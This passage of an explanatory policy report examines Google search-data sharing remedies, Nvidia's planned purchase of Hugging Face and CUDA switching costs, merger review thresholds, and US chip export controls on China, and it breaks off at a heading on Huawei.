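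Better results would also have to attract users, and they seem to have little effect on which search engine people use. For some participants who had switched to Bing, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results, putting the least relevant first. These participants rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Google's data would probably improve results much less than reversing every results page worsened them. When the researchers simulated data sharing, market shares and the benefit to users changed little.

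Allcott and colleagues call the data analysis more speculative than the rest of their work because it needs strong assumptions. They tested only desktop search, and a two-week trial could miss people who would abandon a weaker engine over several years. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

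### Evidence that data matter more

The estimate is for Bing, which already has the second-most data in this market. If the same curve held for an engine with a sixteenth of Bing's data, that engine would gain about 2.6 percentage points, twice as much as Bing. Small engines and newcomers have the most to learn from rare queries, and they include many of the companies the European decision is meant to help. But the curve comes from Bing's logs, and nobody knows whether it holds for engines so much smaller than Bing.

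Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a smaller company, a Chinese technology firm that had been using suggestions from a leading search engine to help complete its users' queries. For 108 days the firm withdrew those suggestions from a random part of a sample of 2.3 million users. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent on average. The loss was 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks but about half that by the end, apparently because the firm collected more data of its own.

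This is proportionally close to the gain Allcott and colleagues predict for Bing, 5.5 percent of its current click-through rate. The effect on search results was smaller. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent change in clicks on suggestions changes clicks on the top result by 1.85 percent, so the average loss would reduce clicks on the top result by less than 1 percent.

The earlier research they survey has mixed findings. Klein and colleagues (2022) concluded that large search engines need to share user data for competing products to improve, and Yoganarasimhan (2020) found significant gains from using personal data to tailor results. But Chiou and Tucker (2017) found no change in click-through rates when Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept individual users' data to 90 days. Google's rivals would mostly miss out on the gains from personal data anyway, since the shared records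 contain no user histories.

The case for sharing may be stronger for chatbots. Allcott and colleagues found that the main obstacle for Bing was that people never tried it, whereas OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU in 2026. If a chatbot with that many users lacks records of what people click on the web, better data might improve it without any change in defaults. No comparable experiment has tested this, and the companies that gain most could be large American ones. The pricing rules allow for that possibility by letting Google charge very large recipients an extra margin.

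For traditional search, the experiment suggests that the American remedy acts on the weaker link and leaves the stronger one partly in place. Google spends about $26 billion a year on default positions and can keep doing so as long as the contracts are not exclusive. However, a ban on payments might change less than the enforcers hope. Google's *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* cites testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they chose Google for its quality. If they would still choose it without payment, few users would come across a rival. Neither data order would affect advantages from other sources, such as mergers and cloud contracts.

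### Can shared searches identify people?

Google's main public objection is privacy. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes its complaint that it would have to hand over "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". In September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to overturn the Commission's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. No ruling on the suspension had been reported by early December.

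The worry has a well-known precedent. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs with each user's name replaced by a number, and journalists identified people by reading all the searches under one number. One user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and the name of a housing development.

Google said its engineers needed less than two hours to identify several people from data prepared under the Commission's draft rules of April 2026. The Commission replied that these were carefully chosen worst cases. In its view, Google had not shown that an attacker could find a particular person, identify the author of a random record or identify many people at once. The final rules are also stricter than the draft Google tested, raising the group size from 50 users to 1,000 and limiting linked searches to three.

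The Commission's outside experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, they correctly linked searches on a similar topic as little as 10 percent of the time, and did hardly better than chance with unrelated ones. This is reassuring because the AOL problem arose from linking unrelated searches. But very similar queries were much easier to link. The experts' report put the success rate for these at 20 percent in groups of 5,000, which the Commission later corrected to about 50 percent.

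*The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, welcomes the stricter rules but finds a weakness in the test for query text. Every word in a query may be common even if the combination is unique. "Headteacher", "divorce" and the name of a village might each pass the threshold but together point to one person. Google raised the same objection. To address this, the Commission relies on the other steps and on contracts that forbid recipients to combine the records with other data or try to identify anyone.

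Google and the Commission disagree about whether the law lets contracts count towards anonymisation. Google argues that EU data protection law requires the data to be anonymous before they leave its servers. The Commission, following draft guidelines written with the EU's data protection board, accepts technical measures that leave a small risk of re-identification and contracts that reduce it further. It also holds that Article 6(11) protects the person who searches and not the person searched for, so a footballer's name can stay in the data. The Wolters Kluwer post rejects this narrower standard and doubts that the General Data Protection Regulation allows it. A stricter standard could make the data less useful, because it would probably bring back much of the deletion that made Google's first offer unattractive.

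The public consultation does little to settle the matter. PPC Land reports that Google contacted more than 60 organisations and individuals about it and confirmed paying several respondents to take part. Rival search engines, which supported broad sharing, stood to gain from it. The Commission says it judged each submission on its merits.

### Copying, pricing and delay

Google also argues that sharing would weaken competitors' incentive to build their own products and would let them benefit from its investment without paying for it. The Chinese experiment gives the first argument some support, since the firm's own suggestions improved faster once it stopped relying on the leader's. But that firm had been borrowing finished suggestions, whereas the European decision gives rivals records from which they still have to build a ranking system, and bars them from showing users answers taken directly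 from those records. American syndication is closer to the Chinese case, because Google delivers results that a competitor can display as they are. Lei and colleagues also point to a middle course, in which a company keeps using the leader's suggestions but ranks them lower, so that it continues to collect data about its own suggestions.

The complaint about investment is partly a dispute about price. Google wanted to charge according to what the data are worth to the buyer. Under its tariffs, a full quarter of EEA data cost about €3.3 million for a company with €50 million to €500 million in search revenue, and €9.9 million for one with over €1 billion. Potential buyers called this unaffordable and argued that Google would collect the data anyway, as a by-product of people using its search engine. The Commission limited the price to the extra cost of preparing and sending the data, plus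 a return no higher than Google's cost of capital. The American court also tied the price to marginal cost.

The Wolters Kluwer post argues that this is a problem because Google gains from supplying the data late or in poor condition. Google would earn almost nothing from its licences, and each one would strengthen its competitors. Unlike Google, the owner of a patent that every phone maker needs usually wants more licensees, since each one pays, so the law mainly has to stop it from charging too much. The decision gives Google up to six months to finalise the price, or longer if the Commission rejects its method, and nobody gets the data in the meantime. The Commission may audit Google's costs, but the calculation starts from figures that Google supplies. In telecoms, by contrast, national regulators have built their own cost models and required companies to keep separate accounts.

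Google's record gives some support to this concern. In March 2025 the Commission asked for one week of Irish search data to test Google's anonymisation. It got proper access in July and found inconsistencies, and Google sent a new dataset in September. Google disputes that it is stalling. It says the new system involves a great deal of work and that the Commission's own expert allowed three to four months for anonymisation alone.

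A higher price would not necessarily solve the problem. Google's internal estimates of what it could charge ran as high as $20 billion to $25 billion, and a price that rivals cannot pay excludes them as effectively as a refusal to share. A rule from patent law would address this more directly by giving the buyer access at a provisional price while the parties dispute the final one. The Commission could add such a rule when it reviews the decision.

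Under the current timetable, Google must start sharing in January 2027, nearly three years after the duty first applied. A further delay would not shorten any recipient's five years, but Google would keep learning from rare searches that its rivals never see.

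## Nvidia, Hugging Face and the cost of switching suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and its lead depends partly on its customers' own work. For nearly twenty years they have written software for its chips, and a customer who changes supplier has to rewrite or replace some of it. A switching cost is the money, time or functionality a customer loses by changing supplier.

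In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia hurt its rivals. In Europe, Hugging Face's low revenue may keep the deal outside the normal merger rules. EU law has made it cheaper to change cloud provider but has done much less to lower the cost of changing chips.

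### How CUDA makes the next project cheaper

Nvidia's main products are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia first built them for video games, and in 2007 it released CUDA, a platform for programming them to do other work. Nvidia and outside programmers then built libraries of ready-made routines for neural networks, and frameworks such as PyTorch that call those libraries. Most AI researchers write only in the framework and never see the CUDA code underneath, but their programs may slow down or fail without it.

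Each project leaves behind tested code, fixes for known faults and engineers who know the tools, so the next project is cheaper on Nvidia's chips. This is close to Arthur's model of adoption, and the engineers resemble David's typists, whose training was harder to change than the machines. Unlike QWERTY, CUDA has an owner, Nvidia, which has paid for much of its development. That investment may well have put the better product in the lead, but it also left Nvidia in charge of a platform that officially supports only Nvidia chips. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has discussed Nvidia's GPUs "combined with its CUDA software" in its analysis of barriers to entry in generative AI.

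The available chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for large ones. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

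Hooker worries that chips specialised for today's networks make it harder to try anything else. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, need operations that current chips and libraries handle badly, so even a small experiment can be slow. The claim is hard to test, because nobody can count the good ideas that researchers dropped for this reason. Neural networks survived decades on unsuitable hardware, which suggests that such hardware delays an idea but doesn't always make researchers abandon it.

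### Who can afford to leave

Suppose a customer spends *E* a year on Nvidia's chips, a rival's chips would save a share *s* of that, and the customer will use the system for *T* years. If moving the code costs *K*, the move pays when

$$s\,E\,T>K.$$

If switching suppliers cuts spending by 20 percent, a start-up that spends $2 million a year would save $1.2 million over three years, too little to justify a move that costs $3 million. A cloud company that spends $2 billion a year would save $1.2 billion over the same period, enough to pay for 400 such moves. Larger companies have more code to move, but probably not a thousand times more, so Nvidia's biggest customers can leave most easily.

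Several of them have partly done so. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and a researcher interviewed for Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI supply chain* (2026) says it builds them because it dislikes depending on Nvidia. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has agreements worth billions of dollars with several AI laboratories and cloud companies, according to Bao, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. (China's own chip makers are building separate software under American export controls.)

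Portable software has also reduced *K*. PyTorch can now compile the same program for several makers' chips, and AI coding agents can do much of the remaining translation. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia's Justin Boitano told analysts a finished model is just numbers, which open programs such as vLLM and SGLang can run on every available type of AI chip. This is largely true of popular models but less so of new research, because the fastest routines exploit the details of one chip. For example, FlashAttention-3, a 2024 method for speeding up language models, was designed around features of Nvidia's H100, so users of other chips had to wait for someone to write an equivalent.

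By 2026, then, leaving Nvidia was easy for a company running a well-known model but still hard for a small team inventing a new one. Nvidia's sales have not suffered so far. Marketplace reported in August that the company expected revenue to grow by 70 percent over the next year. Rapid growth is weak evidence of lock-in, though, since customers may simply find its chips better.

### Why Nvidia wants Hugging Face

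Nvidia gave the price as $12,930,300,000 and said that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Estrada (2026) calculates in *Fortune* that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia must therefore expect most of the benefit to come from something other than Hugging Face's current business.

Nvidia would most obviously gain from the deal through chip sales. Its revenue was more than $200 billion in its last full financial year, so a 1 percent increase would bring in over thirteen times Hugging Face's revenue. Nvidia could earn that fairly, because wider use of open models raises demand for every manufacturer's chips. It could also earn it by steering developers towards its own chips, which is the theory of harm, the regulators' term for how a deal might damage competition.

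Hugging Face could steer developers toward Nvidia's chips without banning rival chips. It maintains widely used libraries that load models and prepare them for particular hardware. If its engineers tested new features on Nvidia's chips first and fixed faults on AMD's chips last, developers would find that Nvidia's chips worked better. Fewer developers would then choose AMD's chips, so fewer would report or repair faults on them, and the gap would grow. The site could also suggest Nvidia hardware by default. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, defaults kept many people on Bing. Developers would probably be more attentive, since slow software costs them money, but many will use whatever the sample code specifies.

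Hugging Face seems to have once shared this concern about dependence. *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (Nolan, 2026) says that it turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly to avoid having a single dominant investor. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, now argues that the sale will spread power currently held by providers of closed models, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. He may be right about models, but the sale could still concentrate power over chips, a possibility that ten civil society organisations raised in a letter asking European authorities to investigate.

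### What the neutrality pledge leaves open

NVIDIA promises that developers will be free to choose their models, clouds and chips, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use the platform. It also promises continued support for other makers' chips. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the pledge will become the central issue in the American and European reviews.

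An outright requirement to use Nvidia chips would clearly breach the pledge. It would be much harder to show that Nvidia had breached it by supporting a rival's new chip three months late, because the pledge sets no standard for the quality or speed of support. It also has no end date and names nobody to check compliance. The Italian software company noze points out in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* that the commitments were made in a blog post. A competition authority could turn them into binding conditions of approval, with a maximum delay for supporting rival chips and an outside monitor. It could also bar Nvidia's sales staff from seeing which chips Hugging Face's customers use.

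Delangue tells doubters that most of the company's work is open source, so anyone unhappy can copy the code and start again. SiliconANGLE considers this threat a stronger check than any promise, because Nvidia paid for trust that it would lose by favouring its own chips. The threat is real for the libraries but weaker for the site, because a copy would start without the 18 million users, and programs all over the world fetch their models from Hugging Face's address. According to noze, the company's download library uses that address by default. A developer can change it with one setting, but a rival would have to persuade millions of developers to do so. If support for other chips declined slowly, it might never annoy enough people at once to cause a large switch.

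Past deals offer a precedent for each side. When Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm in 2020, it promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, including its own rivals. Regulators were not convinced, the US Federal Trade Commission sued, and Nvidia gave up in 2022. But when Microsoft bought the code-sharing site GitHub in 2018, the European Commission approved the deal without conditions because it saw no incentive for Microsoft to undermine the site's openness. GitHub still hosts code for Microsoft's competitors. The GitHub deal is probably the closer parallel to Hugging Face, although nearly all of Nvidia's profit depends on the chips the pledge concerns, while Microsoft had many other sources of income.

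### The American and French inquiries

The Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point" for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. This inquiry is running alongside a broader investigation of the company that began under President Biden.

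Bao reports that the broader investigation includes Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose programs distribute work across large groups of chips. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and its processors based on designs by the start-up Groq. Such an offer could extend Nvidia's lead into new markets even if rivals there had better products. A cloud company that needs 10,000 GPUs may accept a worse network switch to avoid a six-month wait for the GPUs. Bao adds that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and need not end in a lawsuit.

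France has its own case against Nvidia, and *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that it was almost complete. An abuse case like this can punish or stop particular conduct, but it usually comes years after the conduct began, when customers may already have built their systems around the supplier. Under merger control, an authority can act before the companies combine, provided it gets to see the deal.

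### How an important purchase can escape review

American companies must generally report a purchase worth more than about $134 million, so a $12.9 billion purchase was certain to attract attention. The rule covers acquisitions, but in December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's chip designs and hired its leading staff for $20 billion without buying the company. *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) describes a letter in which Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked whether the arrangement was meant to avoid antitrust law. The Justice Department has been looking into the same question.

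The EU instead uses turnover, and at least two of the companies must normally each have more than €250 million of it in the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). An alternative test goes as low as €100 million. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about €130 million, so it would have to earn more than three quarters of that in the EU to meet even the lower figure.

Turnover measures a company's current sales, which are a reasonable guide to the importance of a cement maker but a poor one for a site that lets people share models for free and plans to earn money later. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that some countries therefore look at the price of a deal, which reflects what the buyer expects the target to become. Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* lists Germany and Austria among them. Germany's threshold is €400 million and Austria's is €200 million, both far below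 the roughly €11 billion Nvidia is paying, though the target must also have significant activity in the country.

If Hugging Face meets that condition, Germany or Austria could examine the deal and ask the Commission to take over. Adobe's $20 billion bid for the design company Figma reached the Commission this way, and the companies abandoned it in 2023 after the Commission objected. The EU could therefore plausibly review the Hugging Face deal. Cheaper purchases, and purchases of companies that do little business in either country, are more likely to escape review.

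### The dispute over Run:ai

In 2024, Nvidia announced that it would buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies share out work among their GPUs. Run:ai had negligible revenue, and the deal fell below the merger notification thresholds of both the EU and Italy. However, Italian law lets the national competition authority "call in" a smaller deal that may pose concrete risks to competition. The authority called in the Run:ai deal, then asked the European Commission to review it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation.

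Article 22 allows such requests, but the EU's highest court had just limited them. In September 2024 it ruled on the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a maker of cancer tests. It held that the Commission may not take a case from a national authority that has no power of its own to review the deal. As the law firm Weil points out, the judgment did not settle whether a discretionary power to call in deals is enough for a referral.

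*Action brought on 10 January 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) summarises Nvidia's case before the EU's General Court. Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in power is so loosely defined, and applies so late, that companies cannot plan around it, and that Italy missed the deadline for its request. The first argument has some force, because fixed thresholds let companies work out in advance who must approve a deal, and a call-in power partly removes that certainty. *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026) reports that the judges asked at a hearing in March why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the national courts.

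The court is due to give its judgment on 16 December 2026, and the losing side can appeal. If Nvidia wins, national authorities could still call in deals and review them on their own. Geoffrey Gray, a senior Irish official, warned in June that several countries would examine the same deal at different times, which he called a "huge headache" (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). If the Commission wins, more countries may adopt call-in powers, and buyers of start-ups will continue to face uncertainty.

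The Commission had already approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. In its press release, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said that Nvidia probably dominates the world market for data-centre GPUs. But it found that Nvidia had neither the ability nor the incentive to make its chips incompatible with other scheduling software, since widely used tools ensure that they work together. It also found that Run:ai did not have a significant market position "today" and that customers had good alternatives. *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), by a coalition of civil society organisations, had argued that the software would become another barrier around Nvidia's chips.

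The approval illustrates a problem that no threshold can solve. An authority has the best chance of changing the outcome if it reviews a purchase early, but the target is then small and its future uncertain. If the authority must show probable harm, it will usually have to approve. The same timing problem appears in Arthur's model. As a compromise, the authority could approve such a deal on condition that the software stays compatible with rival chips for a fixed period. This would be a small burden on a buyer that had no plans to exclude anyone.

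### Changing clouds and changing chips

Other laws try to make it easier to leave a supplier instead of stopping a leader from growing. The EU Data Act, whose main rules have applied since September 2025, covers companies that rent out computing power or software online. These providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must normally complete the move within 30 days or explain why they need longer, up to seven months. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge switching fees, including those some used to charge for moving data out.

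In the earlier formula, these rules reduce *K* for a customer who switches clouds but do little for one who switches chips. A provider of basic computing services must help the customer achieve comparable results elsewhere, but it doesn't have to rewrite a CUDA program to run on AMD chips.

Making it cheaper to switch clouds may even favour Nvidia. Every large cloud offers Nvidia's GPUs, so a program written for them can move from Amazon to Microsoft with few changes. Amazon's own AI chips are available mainly through Amazon, so writing programs for them makes a customer more dependent on that cloud. A developer may therefore choose CUDA to avoid being tied to a cloud provider. If chips were interchangeable too, developers would not have to choose between depending on Nvidia and depending on a cloud, but no EU law requires that.

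The Digital Markets Act covers cloud services in principle, but its usual test for a gatekeeper is based on user numbers, including at least 45 million consumers a month. That suits a social network better than a service sold to businesses. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers anyway, and aimed to finish them in about a year. It also opened a third investigation into whether the Act's duties deal well enough with obstacles to interoperability and other problems in the cloud. Designating either company's cloud services would not bring CUDA under the Act, because the Act's list of services does not include chips or the software for programming them.

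A duty of interoperability could require Nvidia to publish enough technical detail for other chips to run programs written for CUDA. Nvidia's licence forbids reverse engineering CUDA's output to run it on other makers' chips. However, EU copyright law already protects some reverse engineering that programmers need to make their own software compatible, and it voids contract terms that remove this protection. Competitors relying on it would still have to keep up with each new version of CUDA, and a publication duty would make that easier. But Nvidia might invest less in improving CUDA if it had to support every rival's chip itself.

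### A dashboard of competition

Market share alone cannot tell a regulator whether customers are locked in. Two chip makers may each have 80 percent of their markets, but in one market a third of customers changed supplier last year and in the other almost none did. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes following six indices together, with weights that differ between technologies and over time. Reiko Aoki works at Japan's competition authority and Hitotsubashi University. For AI chips, her indices might translate into measures like these:

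| Index | Possible measure for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Market power | Profit margin on chips of similar performance |
| Entry and scaling | New suppliers that reach large-scale production |
| Innovation | Yearly gain in performance per dollar |
| Market mobility | Changes in suppliers' shares and ranking |
| Switching | Cost and time of moving a working system to other chips |
| Access to strategic inputs | Waiting times for advanced manufacturing and memory |

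The switching index would be the most useful here, but its data would be the hardest to collect. A regulator could pay engineers to move the same ten programs from Nvidia's chips to two rivals' chips every year and record how many hours it took. If the hours fell each year, the case for intervention would weaken, even if Nvidia's share stayed high. Variable weights allow for differences between markets, but they also let a regulator or a company choose the weights that suit its argument. Authorities would do better to publish the weights in advance and use the dashboard to decide which markets to investigate, since none of the indices can show why a number changed.

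### Entry, falling prices and a possible crash

Opponents of intervention can point to several signs of healthy competition. Hugging Face alone offers over 3 million models, and start-ups compete with the largest technology companies to build new ones. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. A regulator who had declared the market closed in 2023 would have failed to anticipate most of these developments.

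This is good evidence against lock-in among models. It is weaker evidence about chips, where Nvidia has kept more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales, after production costs, in each of its last three full financial years. Cheap or free models increase demand for the chips that run them, so Nvidia can benefit from strong competition among model makers while facing less of it itself. Even so, the rival chips show that high profits are attracting competitors. The best-founded concern is for smaller developers who can't afford to build or adopt an alternative on their own, and who are also the most likely to depend on Hugging Face.

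Competition that depends on cheap investment money may not last. Tom Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the American crash of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers reorganised and combined many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the network.

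A crash would not automatically help Nvidia. As Marketplace describes, the company invests in some of its customers, which then buy more of its chips, so it could lose both the investments and the sales. Bankrupt companies would also sell chips cheaply, and new firms could use them, much as internet companies used the cheap fibre-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom. But most buyers of whole companies would be firms that still had cash. Competition law is more lenient when the target would otherwise close, and falling prices would push more purchases below the German and Austrian price thresholds. A start-up worth €1 billion before the crash might sell for €150 million after it, below both thresholds.

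## Chip export controls and the lead between countries

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. The United States uses these controls to keep the most advanced AI chips, most of them Nvidia's, out of China. Competition authorities usually try to limit a leader's advantage, but the US government is trying to widen its country's lead. It hopes that a shortage of chips now will cause Chinese companies to train weaker models, earn less from them and fall further behind.

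By late 2026 China had far less computing power than the United States, but its best models were only months behind, with no clear sign that they were falling further behind. Export controls may help Chinese chip makers by removing their strongest competitor. How much that matters depends largely on how many chips China can manufacture, which the United States also tries to limit.

### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

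In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Unlike the old aim, the new one does not specify a lead that would be large enough.

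Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first of a series of rules. It tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to more chips and more countries |
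| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" sets up worldwide tiers of access to chips and controls some AI models |
| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume |
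| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and formally withdraws most of the diffusion rule |

The diffusion rule hardly took effect. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and BIS abandoned it that month after industry and allied governments protested.

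BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling H200-class chips to China. Sales must not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. China may receive at most half as many units of each product as American customers do, which preserves an American lead. Newer and faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

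The November rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies get around export controls by renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power (equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips) to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

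### How a shortage of chips is supposed to grow

Chip export controls rely on a reinforcing loop. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and train larger models. Better models attract more paying customers, and the developer can use that revenue to buy more chips.

The controls act mainly on the first link, the supply of chips. Some block finished chips, and others block the memory and equipment China needs to make its own. The November rule acts one step later, on training runs that use chips outside China. The diffusion rule would also have controlled some models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but BIS has now removed that control.

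A shortage can last for years without compounding. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the computing power China obtains in round *t* as a fraction of what the United States obtains. The controls let through a fraction *c*, and *e* measures how strongly a shortfall in one round reduces what China can afford in the next:

$$x_{t+1}=c\,x_t^{\,e}.$$

Suppose the two countries start level and the controls let half the chips through. If the state or a rich parent company pays for chips regardless of model revenue, *e* is 0 and China stays at a half. If *e* is 1/2, China falls to 35 percent in the second round and 30 percent in the third, and settles at a quarter. Early denial is most powerful if *e* is 1 or more, because only then does the fraction keep shrinking towards zero. When *e* is exactly 1, it falls from a half to a quarter to an eighth.

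Nobody has measured *e*, but there is some evidence about revenue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That would be consistent with a strong feedback loop. However, Chinese developers also give many models away, and some belong to larger companies that can pay for chips with revenue from advertising or cloud computing. Their chip purchases may therefore depend much less on AI revenue than a start-up's would.

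### Two years behind in chips, months behind in models

Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. The American total is thus about 7.2 times as large. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both countries' totals grew at that rate, China would take

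$$\frac{\ln 7.2}{\ln 2.5}\approx 2.2\ \text{years}$$

to reach the present American level.

The gap in models is much shorter. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into an index of capability, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. The two figures are compatible because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

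More recent evidence also points to a gap of months. In 2026, models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. This is an imperfect stand-in for the gap between the countries, although the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. One of these is Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that, of 35 benchmarks chosen by Moonshot, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

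A lead in chips seems to carry over only partly into a lead in models. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and rank posts and advertisements, which does not directly produce better models. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and rent chips abroad. If the effects of China's chip shortfall were compounding strongly, the gap in months between the two countries' models should have widened since 2022, but the figures don't show that it has. Without the controls, however, the gap might have closed. Comparing the two countries over time cannot settle how much the controls achieved, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have done with the chips they could not get.

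### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate counts chips by peak speed, so a chip that performs twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

The smuggling estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the missing or diverted chips in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell. The combined 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The true total is a quarter higher than what investigators found if they have detected 80 percent of diverted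 chips, but ten times as high if they have detected 10 percent.

About half of the reported total comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly states only that servers worth $510 million reached China. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list remain unproven.

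In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference. Chinese sellers also described simpler methods to journalists, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

Smuggling has probably weakened the controls considerably, but Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is only about 3 percent of the world's AI total. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which makes suppliers check who their customers are, to enforce its existing rules and learn how companies get around them.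 The dispute over enforcement has reached Congress. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026.

### Huawei's chips and software

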